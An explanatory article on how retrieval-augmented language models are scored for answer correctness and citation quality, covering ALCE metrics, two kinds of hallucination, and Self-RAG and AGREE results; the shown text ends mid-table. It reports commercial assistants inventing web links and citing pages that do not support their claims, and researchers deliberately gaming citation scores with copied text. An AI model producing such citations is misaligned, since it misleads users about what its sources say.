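# Answer correctness and citation quality in retrieval-augmented language models: the trade-off and the two kinds of hallucination behind it

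## How does a model answer with citations, and how is the answer scored?

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text and writes by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its prose is fluent, but it sometimes makes plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question. The model receives these documents with the question and writes its answer from them. Many RAG systems also add citations so that readers can check each statement against its source.

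Researchers score such an answer in two ways. Answer correctness measures how much of a reference answer the response contains, whatever its citations. Citation quality measures whether the cited passages support the sentences they accompany. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method called Automatic Preference Optimization (APO), reported a trade-off between the two in several systems, where better citations went along with fewer correct answers or the reverse. This is surprising, since a model that keeps to good sources might be expected to get more right. Any explanation depends on exactly what the two scores count, which is not quite what their names suggest.

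### From question to cited answer

Most research on the subject follows the set-up of ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues built in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). ALCE is a fixed collection of questions, documents and scoring rules that anyone can use to test a system.

Before the model answers a question, a search program retrieves passages for it to use. Gao and colleagues split their document collections into 100-word passages, short enough for a person to check and for several to fit into a model's input. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia gave 21 million passages. They searched these with GTR, a program that converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. For a second collection, 899 million passages from web pages, they used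 BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

The search returns 100 passages, but the basic configuration puts only the top five in the prompt, because the version of ChatGPT that Gao and colleagues mainly tested in 2023 could take in only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. The prompt contains an instruction, two worked examples, the numbered and titled passages, and the question, in that order. The instruction tells the model to write an answer "using only the provided search results", warns that some of them may be irrelevant, and asks for one to three citations in every sentence.

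The model answers in ordinary prose with markers such as [1] or [2][3] in its sentences, and each number refers to a passage in the prompt. A marker can be wrong, because the model generates citations in the same way as any other text. It can write a sentence from its parametric knowledge (information learned in training) and put a plausible number after it.

The instruction also does not ensure that the passages contain the answer. On ASQA, one of ALCE's datasets, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the short answers used for scoring, and the top 100 contained 78.4%. A model that was given the top five passages and followed the instruction strictly could therefore score at most 56.8%.

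In some systems, the model answers first and a program then looks for supporting passages. This is called post-hoc citation, as opposed to the one-pass citation just described. A model may also name sources from memory, without any search, but early models did this badly. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT gave correct or partly correct answers about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

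Standard RAG retrieves documents but does not tie statements to them, so a developer has to add that function, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber explain in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. Of the 134 papers they surveyed, 62% used in-line citation markers. They also counted 300 evaluation metrics, but found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one paper had used. ALCE is one of the two, which is the main reason its scores are reported so often.

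### What counts as support

The usual definition of support is attribution to identified sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to source passages *P* if an ordinary reader would agree, at a confidence level chosen by the evaluators, with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks what his first solo album was, then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The annotator can't check that reply on its own, because "he" and the date depend on the conversation, so the annotator first rewrites it to say that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birthday (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) supports this statement,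 because the reader can work out his age from the dates even though the paragraph doesn't state it.

The test does not assess whether a statement is true, so "According to this web page, the Moon is hollow" can be an accurate attribution. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgments of factuality and would measure the quality of a source separately.

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so benchmarks run the test with an entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, compared 12 automatic methods on 11 datasets that people had labelled by hand, and large entailment models were among the strongest. Like Rashkin and colleagues, they required a text to be faithful to its source regardless of whether it is true in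 the real world, partly because people's judgments about the real world vary with their knowledge and beliefs.

The entailment model in ALCE is called TRUE. It has 11 billion parameters, learned from six existing collections of text pairs, and outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues use it for all citation scoring and part of the correctness scoring.

### Scoring correctness

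Answers come in different shapes, so each dataset has its own correctness score.

**ASQA** consists of ambiguous factual questions. "When did the US break away from England?" has at least two defensible answers, the declaration of independence in July 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in September 1783, and a good response covers both. The dataset supplies the short answers. The score is short-answer recall (papers usually write "exact match recall" or "EM recall"):

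$$\text{short-answer recall} = \frac{\text{reference short answers that appear word for word in the response}}{\text{all reference short answers}}$$

The matching allows for small differences of form and accepts alternative names that the dataset lists.

**QAMPARI** asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appeared. A question has 13 correct answers on average, and few users want all of them, so Gao and colleagues use *recall-5*, which is the share of correct answers found, except that a response with at least five correct answers gets full marks. They also report answer precision, the share of listed items that are correct. This is separate from citation precision, which is described below.

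**ELI5** takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". These are mostly how and why questions (how do student loans affect getting a mortgage?), so answers can't be scored by looking for a short string. Gao and colleagues instead had an earlier OpenAI model break each reference answer into three short claims. *Claim recall* is the share of those claims that the response entails, as determined by TRUE. Scores are low, and ChatGPT with five passages got 12.0 out of 100. But an open question has many good answers, and a sensible response may contain none of the three chosen claims, so this score does not mean ChatGPT was 88% wrong.

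Li and colleagues added **StrategyQA**, which is not part of ALCE, in their tests of APO. Its yes-or-no questions don't spell out the reasoning steps needed to answer them. For example, answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which gave the dataset's original paper its title, requires working out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

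### Scoring citations

According to Li and colleagues' 2023 survey, references should fully support every claim, and each reference should directly support the claim it is attached to. ALCE measures the first requirement as citation recall and the second as citation precision.

Scoring starts by splitting the response into statements. In ALCE, each sentence is a statement, except on QAMPARI, where each list item is one. An item such as "Mulan" is not a claim by itself, so scoring code in ALCE's style, such as SHEN1017's *evaluator.py*, puts the question in front of the item before passing it to the entailment model. Let $s_i$ be a statement, $C_i$ the set of passages it cites, and $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ the output (1 or 0) of the entailment model, TRUE.

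A statement gets a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and its cited passages, joined together into one text, entail it:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Citation recall* is the average of $r_i$ over the statements in the response, so an uncited statement lowers it just as a badly cited one does.

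Precision looks at citations one by one, and here ALCE needs a rule for deciding when a citation is superfluous. A citation $c$ in $C_i$ is *irrelevant* if both of these hold:

$$\phi(c,\, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1$$

A citation does not count as good if the passage cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it without this one. Under the second condition, passages that each supply half of the evidence still count as good citations. Under the first, if two passages each prove the statement, both count, because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim and readers may welcome it.

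A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. *Citation precision* is the average of these scores over all citations in the response. When a statement has only one citation, that citation's score therefore equals the statement's recall. When the cited passages do not fully support a statement, all of its citations score 0, even those that support part of it.

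Gao and colleagues report recall and precision separately. Later papers usually add *citation F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) writes out for ALCE as

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

where $r$ is citation recall and $p$ is citation precision.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A system with a precision of 90 and a recall of 30 has an F1 of 45, while the ordinary average is 60.

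To check the automatic scores, Gao and colleagues had people judge a sample of responses. The automatic scores matched the human ones in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement is lower for precision mainly because TRUE has no category for partial support. The automatic scores ranked the three systems in that comparison in the same order as the human judges did. They have other weaknesses, however, which matter when a paper presents a higher score as proof of less hallucination.

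### A worked example

Suppose a user asks which countries hosted the men's football World Cup from 1986 to 1998. The reference answer has four short answers: Mexico (1986), Italy (1990), the United States (1994) and France (1998). The search puts three passages into the prompt. Passage 1 covers Mexico's tournament and passage 2 covers Italy's. Passage 3 is about World Cup football but contains neither a host nor a date. The model writes:

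> Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup [1]. Italy hosted the 1990 World Cup [2]. The United States hosted the 1994 World Cup [3].

The correctness score is 3/4 because three of the four reference answers appear in the model's answer. Recall-5 would also be 3/4, since there are fewer than five reference answers. No passage mentions the United States as host, so the model must have supplied it from training, but it still gets full credit. A stricter measure, passage-grounded correctness, would not give that credit.

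Passage 1 entails the first sentence and passage 2 entails the second, but passage 3 does not entail the third. The third sentence is true, but citation recall measures only whether the cited passages support each sentence. Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 2/3. Each sentence has one citation, so precision is also 2/3. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore 2/3.

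The irrelevance rule applies only when a sentence has several citations. If the model had cited passages 1 and 3 for Mexico, passage 3 would count as irrelevant because it doesn't support the sentence on its own and passage 1 supports the sentence without it. Recall would stay at 2/3, but precision would fall to 2/4. If the model had written one sentence about Mexico and Italy and cited passages 1 and 2, both citations would count as good because removing either would leave the sentence without full support.

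Citation scores depend on how the answer is divided into sentences. If the answer names all three hosts in a single sentence with all three citations at the end, there is only one statement to score. The passages do not entail the whole sentence, so recall and precision both drop to 0, even though the facts and sources are the same and correctness stays at 3/4. *ALiiCE*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues, addresses this by splitting sentences into atomic claims before scoring, but most work on citations still scores sentence by sentence.

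### How the two scores come apart

The correctness calculation uses the response and the reference answer, and the citations play no part in it. The citation calculation uses the response and the cited passages, and the reference answer plays no part in that. Small changes to the World Cup answer are enough to separate them:

| Version of the answer | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
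|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Without the sentence on the United States | 2/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With a fourth sentence naming France, uncited | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| With all citations removed | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An error in a source has a similar effect. If passage 3 wrongly named Canada as the 1994 host and the model repeated the error, correctness would be 2/4 and every citation score would be perfect.

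In an extreme case of this, Gao and colleagues deliberately gamed the citation scores on ASQA by using the first two sentences of the top search result as the response and citing that result for both. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7, far above ChatGPT's 73.6 and 72.5, but short-answer recall was only 18.9, against ChatGPT's 40.4. They insist on reporting the scores together because a copied response can be faithful to its source but cover the question poorly.

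Answers can also be more correct but less well supported by their citations. In a test on ELI5, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and the best-matching passage was then attached to each sentence. Claim recall was 18.6, up from 12.0 when the same model answered from five retrieved passages, but citation recall fell from 51.1 to 15.5. A reading of the responses showed that irrelevant passages in the prompt had distracted the model. Without passages, it often wrote correct statements that resembled nothing the search had found, so there was little to cite.

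## How do generation hallucination and attribution hallucination differ?

Li and colleagues thought that the trade-off they found was "possibly due to" two kinds of error. They define *generation hallucination* as "content that is not based on factual information" and *attribution hallucination* as a cited statement that is "unfaithful or not supported by the referred source content". Because the first is an error about the world and the second is an error about a source, a sentence can contain either, both or neither.

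### Truth and support

The World Cup answer can illustrate all four combinations. Keep its sentences on Mexico and Italy, which are true and have good citations, and change only the third sentence and the passage it cites:

| | Passage 3 supports the sentence | Passage 3 does not support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | "The United States hosted the 1994 World Cup [3]." Passage 3 names the United States as host. No hallucination. Correctness 3/4, citation F1 1. | The same sentence, but passage 3 names no host. Attribution hallucination. Correctness 3/4, citation F1 2/3. |
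| The sentence is false | "Canada hosted the 1994 World Cup [3]." Passage 3 wrongly names Canada as host. Generation hallucination. Correctness 2/4, citation F1 1. | The sentence about Canada, but passage 3 names no host. Both hallucinations. Correctness 2/4, citation F1 2/3. |

The citation scores differ between the columns but not between the rows, because the entailment model does not check whether a statement is true. A passage may be wrong only because it is old. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, use the term "outdatedness hallucination" for answers that are no longer correct. A model that looks up a current officeholder in ALCE's 2018 copy of Wikipedia could easily give such an answer and cite it flawlessly.

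Correctness seems to differ between the rows in the same way, though partly by accident. The answer about Canada scores 2/4 because it lacks the words "United States", and deleting the sentence would also give 2/4. "Canada, not the United States, hosted the 1994 World Cup" would score 3/4, because it contains the reference answer word for word. Adding a sentence with a false host for 2002 would not lower the score.

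Claim recall on ELI5 also doesn't penalise a model for adding wrong information. Among the correctness measures in ALCE, only answer precision on QAMPARI does. So a drop in correctness is weak evidence of more generation hallucination, since the model may just have written less.

Citation scores fit attribution hallucination better, though not perfectly. An uncited sentence about France lowers citation recall, but it can't be an attribution hallucination because it has no cited source to misrepresent. Sentences with several citations are also a problem, because Li and colleagues define the error for a statement and "one citation", whereas ALCE evaluates the cited passages together. If a single sentence on Mexico and Italy cites passages 1 and 2, it would count as two attribution hallucinations under the definition, taken literally, but receive full marks under ALCE. ALCE's treatment is more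 sensible, since the reader has all the evidence.

### A second usage in the same paper

APO trains a model on pairs of good and deliberately bad sentences, so Li and colleagues needed a list of ways a sentence can be bad. They based it on whether the source document is relevant (helps answer the question) and whether it supports the sentence, but not on whether the sentence is true.

Text that is *irrelevant but supported* follows from its document, but the document is no help with the question. Li and colleagues attribute this error to attribution hallucination. They attribute text that is *relevant but unsupported* to generation hallucination, and divide it into three types:

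- **Fabrication:** the sentence contains information that no reference document provides.
- **Mistaken synthesis:** the sentence mixes up facts from several documents.
- **Unintentional omission:** the sentence uses the documents but leaves out key points.

They left out text that is both irrelevant and unsupported, because a model learns little from such easy examples.

The list of errors doesn't match the definitions. The true sentence about the United States cites a passage that names no host, so by definition it is only an attribution hallucination. In the list, it is a fabrication, and so a generation hallucination, even though it is true. If the model writes "A football match lasts 90 minutes [3]" and passage 3 gives that length, the sentence is true and supported, so neither definition applies. In the list, however, it is an attribution hallucination because it has nothing to do with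 the question. The two usages of "attribution hallucination" have no cases in common, because the definition covers only unsupported statements and the list covers only supported ones.

Li and colleagues write that irrelevant text "derives from" attribution hallucination and that unsupported text is "the result of" generation hallucination, so they may have meant to distinguish errors in choosing a document from errors in writing the sentence. That distinction is reasonable, but it differs from the one they defined.

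The other explanation is that "factual information" meant the retrieved documents. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) contrasts work that takes world knowledge as the "fact" with work that takes the source text as the "fact". The second definition makes factuality the same as faithfulness, so every sentence that the documents don't support is a generation hallucination, as in the list. But generation and attribution hallucination then mostly overlap. A sentence that its cited passage doesn't support would be a pure attribution hallucination only if another retrieved passage supported it.

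### What the second usage does to a count

The confusion affects the examples Li and colleagues published from their own system. Asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis, the model wrote that their first home game there was against the Chicago Bears in October 1996, and cited passage 1. None of the passages mentions the Bears. Two break off at the words "against the", and the model apparently filled in the rest. Li and colleagues class this as fabrication, but it could also be classed as mistaken synthesis, because the model took the date from a sentence about a different stadium.

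In their example of mistaken synthesis, the model described Real Madrid's victory in the 2018 Champions League final as the club's 12th title and cited a passage about that final. The club won its 12th title in the 2017 final, which another passage describes.

In both examples, the statement is false and the cited passage does not support it. Each fits the definitions of both generation hallucination and attribution hallucination, but Li and colleagues count each only as a generation hallucination.

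To produce fabrications for training, they instructed the model to ignore the evidence and write something relevant to the answer so far. The instruction doesn't require the statement to be false, so a true sentence from the model's parametric knowledge would also count as a fabrication.

Any count of the two errors therefore depends heavily on how the terms are used. Li and colleagues reviewed 50 faulty responses by hand and classed about a quarter of the errors as attribution hallucination and the rest as generation hallucination. But they had picked those responses because the entailment model flagged errors in their attribution. By the definition, nearly all of the flagged errors should be attribution hallucinations, apart from sentences with no citation and mistakes by the entailment model. It would take a fact-check to find out how many were also generation hallucinations, because the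 published categories don't show this. A response that faithfully repeated a wrong passage would have passed the entailment test and been left out of the sample.

Omission fits the list least well, because Li and colleagues classify it as "unsupported" text but also write that it involves no factual errors. One of their training examples is a list of ingredients for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich that leaves out the jelly. The shorter list is unhelpful, but it isn't false, and any passage that supports the full list also supports the shorter one, because a text that entails "A and B" entails "A".

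Other researchers disagree about whether incompleteness is hallucination. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate problem, using the example of a model that promises four steps for changing a tyre and gives only the first two. Zhao and colleagues include incomplete answers under "instruction deviation hallucination".

The example of omission from APO's own output is missing a citation. A sentence about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution combines facts from passages 4 and 5 but cites only passage 5. It also says Lincoln signed the resolution on 1 February 1865 "after" Congress passed it on 7 February, an impossible order that should count as a factual error. A missing fact lowers correctness and a missing citation lowers citation recall, so a single count of "omissions" can't explain a trade-off between the two.

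From here on, "factual" means true of the world. A generation hallucination is a false statement, and an attribution hallucination is a cited statement that its source does not support. An omission is neither kind of hallucination.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Most of the literature uses a different pair of terms. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) defines *factuality hallucination* as a discrepancy between the generated text and verifiable facts about the world. It includes contradictions of known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and fabrications that nobody can verify, such as a "Parisian tiger" driven to extinction by the building of the Eiffel Tower. *Faithfulness hallucination* is output that departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the rest of the answer. For example, a retrieved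 passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges".

Generation hallucination is close to factuality hallucination, but the two differ on claims that nobody can verify. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as conflicting with the facts, but they acknowledge that others don't.

The match between attribution hallucination and faithfulness hallucination is looser. A model that answers a question when the user asked for a translation is unfaithful, but no citation is involved. The reverse can happen too. "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup [2]" agrees with the supplied context, because passage 1 contains the fact, but passage 2 is about Italy. The sentence is faithful to the context as a whole and is still an attribution hallucination. (Citation faithfulness, which is about whether the model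 used the source it cites, is something else again.)

Misplaced and missing citations of this kind are common in practice. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) split answers from commercial assistants into individual claims and looked for support in the web pages the search had returned. They found that 30–46% of claims were supported by the citations directly after them, and a substantial further share by other citations in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in search results the assistant never cited.

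In the same data, the two errors often seem to go together. Amani and colleagues had a language model rate the factuality of claims on a five-point scale. For GPT-5.3, claims supported by the citation next to them averaged 3.47, and claims with no support in any cited or retrieved page averaged 2.60. The gap was smaller for Grok 4.3 (3.41 against 2.86) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.00 against 2.66). The ratings are rough, since in a check on 30 whole responses the automatic rating came within one point of the human rating only two-thirds of the time. Still, supported claims scored higher for all three models, which makes it harder to treat the two hallucinations as independent.

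The terminology remains unsettled. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping schemes and calls for a common one. Even similar terms can have different meanings. Zhang and colleagues use "context-conflicting" for a hallucination that contradicts something the model wrote earlier, while Zhao and colleagues use "context inconsistency" for a contradiction of the retrieved references. Some researchers also separate *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. ALCE's citation scores don't distinguish these two types because its entailment model gives both a 0.

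### Invented references and dead links

In ALCE, a citation is a number that refers to a passage in the prompt, so a model has little opportunity to invent a source. Commercial assistants cite web addresses, which can be made up. A statement that cites a page that never existed is an attribution hallucination even if the statement is true, because the page can't support it. The citation is also a small factual error, since it implies that the page exists.

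A dead link is different because the page may have supported the statement when the assistant read it, but the reader can no longer check.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish stale links from hallucinated ones. They requested every cited address and, when one failed, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. They classed a failed link as *stale* if the archive had a copy from any date and as *hallucinated* if it had none.

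They applied this test to ten systems on 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Some of the systems were ordinary models with web search. Two were "deep research" agents, which search and read in many steps before they write a long report. The results for six of the ten give the range:

| System | Links tested | Failed | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
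| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The types of failed links may indicate how each system produces its addresses. Four OpenAI search models, including the two in the table, had no stale links, which would fit a model that sometimes writes addresses from memory. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's research agent were stale, as expected if it retrieved real pages through an out-of-date index. Rao and colleagues could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

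They also report that research agents invent links at a higher rate than search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison depends mostly on Gemini's agent, which cited 113 links per question and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push the rates up, because the test counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive copied it. Amani and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer assistants and found only about 1–2% of links hallucinated. In ChatGPT conversations, the rate was 2.00% for links that the search tool had returned and 0.97% for links that the model had supplied from elsewhere. A search engine rarely returns a page that never existed, so many of the 2.00% are probably real pages that vanished without a copy.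 If the test has a false-alarm rate of that size, Gemini's 13.3% is still a serious problem, but a good part of Claude's 3.0% could be false alarms.

Invented links are easy to find automatically. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but most of those sampled were live or merely blocked.

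However, a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten search-based models to 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. All of these pages were real and accessible, so a link checker would have found no errors. A language model used as a judge classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting their source, with rates for individual models ranging from 12.3% to 44.9%. In most of these cases, the claim did not appear on the cited page at all.

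## Which systems gained citation quality and lost correct answers?

Li and colleagues tried to use the two hallucinations to explain a trade-off that comes from a single table in their paper. They named two systems from 2023, Self-RAG and AGREE, in versions built on Llama-2-13B, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model. Both systems teach a model to check its own sentences against retrieved passages, and both favour candidate texts that the passages support. Neither checks candidates against a reference answer at that stage, so some loss of correct answers might be expected. The results show this loss in some places but not others.

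### How Self-RAG works

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, trained a model to insert short judgments of its own work into its text. They added these judgments, called *reflection tokens*, to the model's vocabulary. There are four types:

- **Retrieval:** whether a search would help with the next sentence (yes, no, or continue with the passage already in use).
- **Relevance:** whether a passage has useful information for the question.
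- **Support:** whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all.
- **Usefulness:** how helpful the response is on a scale of 1 to 5, regardless of whether it is factual.

To produce training data, Asai and colleagues collected thousands of such judgments from GPT-4 and trained a smaller "critic" model to imitate them. The critic then added reflection tokens to about 146,000 existing question-answer pairs, along with retrieved passages where a search would help. The researchers trained Llama 2 on this annotated text by ordinary next-word prediction. The finished model generates its own reflection tokens, so it no longer needs the critic.

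When it answers a question, Self-RAG writes one sentence at a time. If it retrieves passages, it drafts a separate candidate sentence from each, so five passages give five candidates. Each candidate $y_t$, drafted from passage $d$, gets a score:

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\, s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\, s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\, s_{\text{use}}$$

The first term is the probability that the model gives the sentence, given the question $x$, the passage and the answer so far. The other terms come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens. For support, full support counts as 1 and partial support as one half:

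$$s_{\text{sup}} = \frac{p(\text{full}) + 0.5\, p(\text{partial})}{p(\text{full}) + p(\text{partial}) + p(\text{none})}$$

By default, relevance and support each have a weight of 1, and usefulness has a weight of 0.5. After each sentence, the system keeps the two best partial answers and extends both. At the end, it returns the better one. This is a *segment-level beam search* with a width of two, where a segment is a sentence.

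The World Cup question shows what the support weight does. Suppose the model has already written its sentence on Mexico and has two candidates for the next one. The first, from passage 2, is "Italy hosted the 1990 World Cup." The second, from passage 3, is "The United States hosted in 1994 and France in 1998", which is true but has no support in the passage. With invented values for each term, the totals are:

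| Candidate | Probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total, support weight 0 | Total, support weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| United States and France | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

If support has no weight, the system picks the second sentence, which adds two correct hosts without evidence. At the default weight, it picks the first sentence, which adds one correct host with a good citation.

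A user can change the weights without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues raised the support weight in a 7-billion-parameter version tested on ASQA, citation precision rose but MAUVE fell. MAUVE is a fluency score that compares a set of model answers with a set of human ones. Their explanation is that longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims without full support.

They describe this as a trade-off between citation precision and completeness, but MAUVE does not measure completeness. Gao and colleagues found that MAUVE is sensitive to length and style, and used it mainly as a sanity check. The published curves show only citation precision and MAUVE, so they do not show whether the higher weight led to fewer correct answers.

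In a separate analysis, Asai and colleagues checked whether each correct answer to short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA appeared in the retrieved text. Only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers did not, compared with 15–20% for Llama-2-Chat (Meta's conversational version of Llama 2) and Alpaca (a Llama model tuned to follow instructions). Self-RAG therefore rarely uses parametric knowledge to fill gaps. This did not make it less accurate on PopQA, where the 13B version answered 55.8% of questions correctly, against 51.8% for Llama-2-Chat with retrieval.

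### How AGREE works

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, trained a model on its own best-supported answers. They selected these answers using a *grounding score*, which is essentially ALCE's citation recall and uses the same entailment model, TRUE.

The training data come from a simple procedure:

1. The untuned model receives a question and five retrieved passages and writes four different answers.
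2. TRUE finds the passage that best supports each sentence and attaches it as a citation if the support score is above 0.7. If no passage scores above 0.5, the sentence goes on a list of unsupported sentences.
3. The answer with the highest grounding score becomes the training example.

Ye and colleagues then trained the model to write the chosen answer with its citations, followed by the list of unsupported sentences. They used 4,500 questions from the datasets Natural Questions (questions from real users), StrategyQA and FEVER (fact-checking). They did not use the reference answers.

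An answer can therefore score higher by containing less. Suppose one of the four World Cup answers names all four hosts in four sentences, but the passages support only two of those sentences. Another names only Mexico and Italy, and the passages support both. Their grounding scores are 0.5 and 1, so the shorter answer becomes the training example. The main safeguard is that all the candidates are the model's own ordinary answers, so training on them should not move it far from its usual answers.

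AGREE also searches repeatedly while it answers, which Ye and colleagues call test-time adaptation. After the first draft, the system keeps the passages the draft cites and searches for more. If the model has listed unsupported sentences, the system uses them as the new search query. Otherwise it searches again with the original question and takes passages the model has not yet seen. The model then writes a new answer from scratch. In the experiments, the model could write up to four drafts.

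In one of their examples, the question is who played the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films. The first draft names only James and Oliver Phelps, the twins who played Fred and George. A further search finds a passage on Chris Rankin, who played Percy, and the new draft includes him. The extra search made the answer more complete and supplied the evidence for the addition.

### What the scores show

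The table shows the results Li and colleagues reported in 2024. In few-shot prompting, an untuned model receives worked examples of cited answers before the question and passages. Correctness is short-answer recall on ASQA, accuracy on StrategyQA and claim recall on ELI5.

| System on Llama-2-13B | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | StrategyQA correctness | StrategyQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
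|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 35.2 | 38.9 | 65.5 | 25.4 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Self-RAG | 31.7 | 70.8 | 62.1 | 33.8 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| AGREE | 39.4 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 18.4 |

Compared with few-shot prompting, Self-RAG loses 2.7 to 3.5 points of correctness and gains 5.1 to 31.9 points of citation F1 on all three datasets. AGREE gains on both measures on ASQA, by 4.2 points of correctness and 26.5 points of citation F1, but it loses 0.9 points of correctness on StrategyQA and 4.0 on ELI5.

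Li and colleagues don't specify which comparison they meant. They may have been comparing Self-RAG with AGREE, since on ASQA and StrategyQA Self-RAG has higher citation F1 and AGREE has higher correctness. But on ELI5, Self-RAG scores higher on both measures.

The numbers also come from several sources. Li and colleagues copied most of them from earlier papers, including the ASQA results for both systems. (They swapped Self-RAG's citation precision and recall, which doesn't affect F1.) But neither system's original paper tested it on ELI5, and Asai and colleagues did not test theirs on StrategyQA either. Three of the six comparisons with few-shot prompting therefore rely on Li and colleagues' own runs of the systems.

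The StrategyQA results are weak evidence of a trade-off. AGREE's loss of 0.9 points amounts to about four questions in Ye and colleagues' test set of 460. At an accuracy near 65%, the standard error on this test set is about 2.2 points, so even Self-RAG's loss of 3.4 points could be largely chance. Retrieval also makes little difference to accuracy on this dataset. Llama-2-13B scored 64.3 without any passages, only 1.2 points below few-shot prompting with passages.

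The ELI5 losses are less likely to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues ran the few-shot baseline three times, and its claim recall had a standard deviation of only 0.4. Self-RAG recovered 20% fewer of the reference claims than this baseline, and AGREE recovered 30% fewer. AGREE gained only 0.2 points of citation precision in return, and nearly all of its gain in F1 came from citation recall.

However, the systems may not have had the same passages. Li and colleagues write that they used the GTR retriever for every baseline, but the few-shot score of 13.4 comes from Gao and colleagues, who used BM25 on ELI5. If both descriptions are accurate, some of the difference could be due to the different retrievers.

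### AGREE on a second model

Ye and colleagues tested AGREE on more datasets and also on text-bison, a Google model. Their results separate the effect of training from the effect of repeated retrieval. Each cell gives correctness, then citation recall:

| Dataset | Base model | Few-shot prompting | AGREE, one search | AGREE, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
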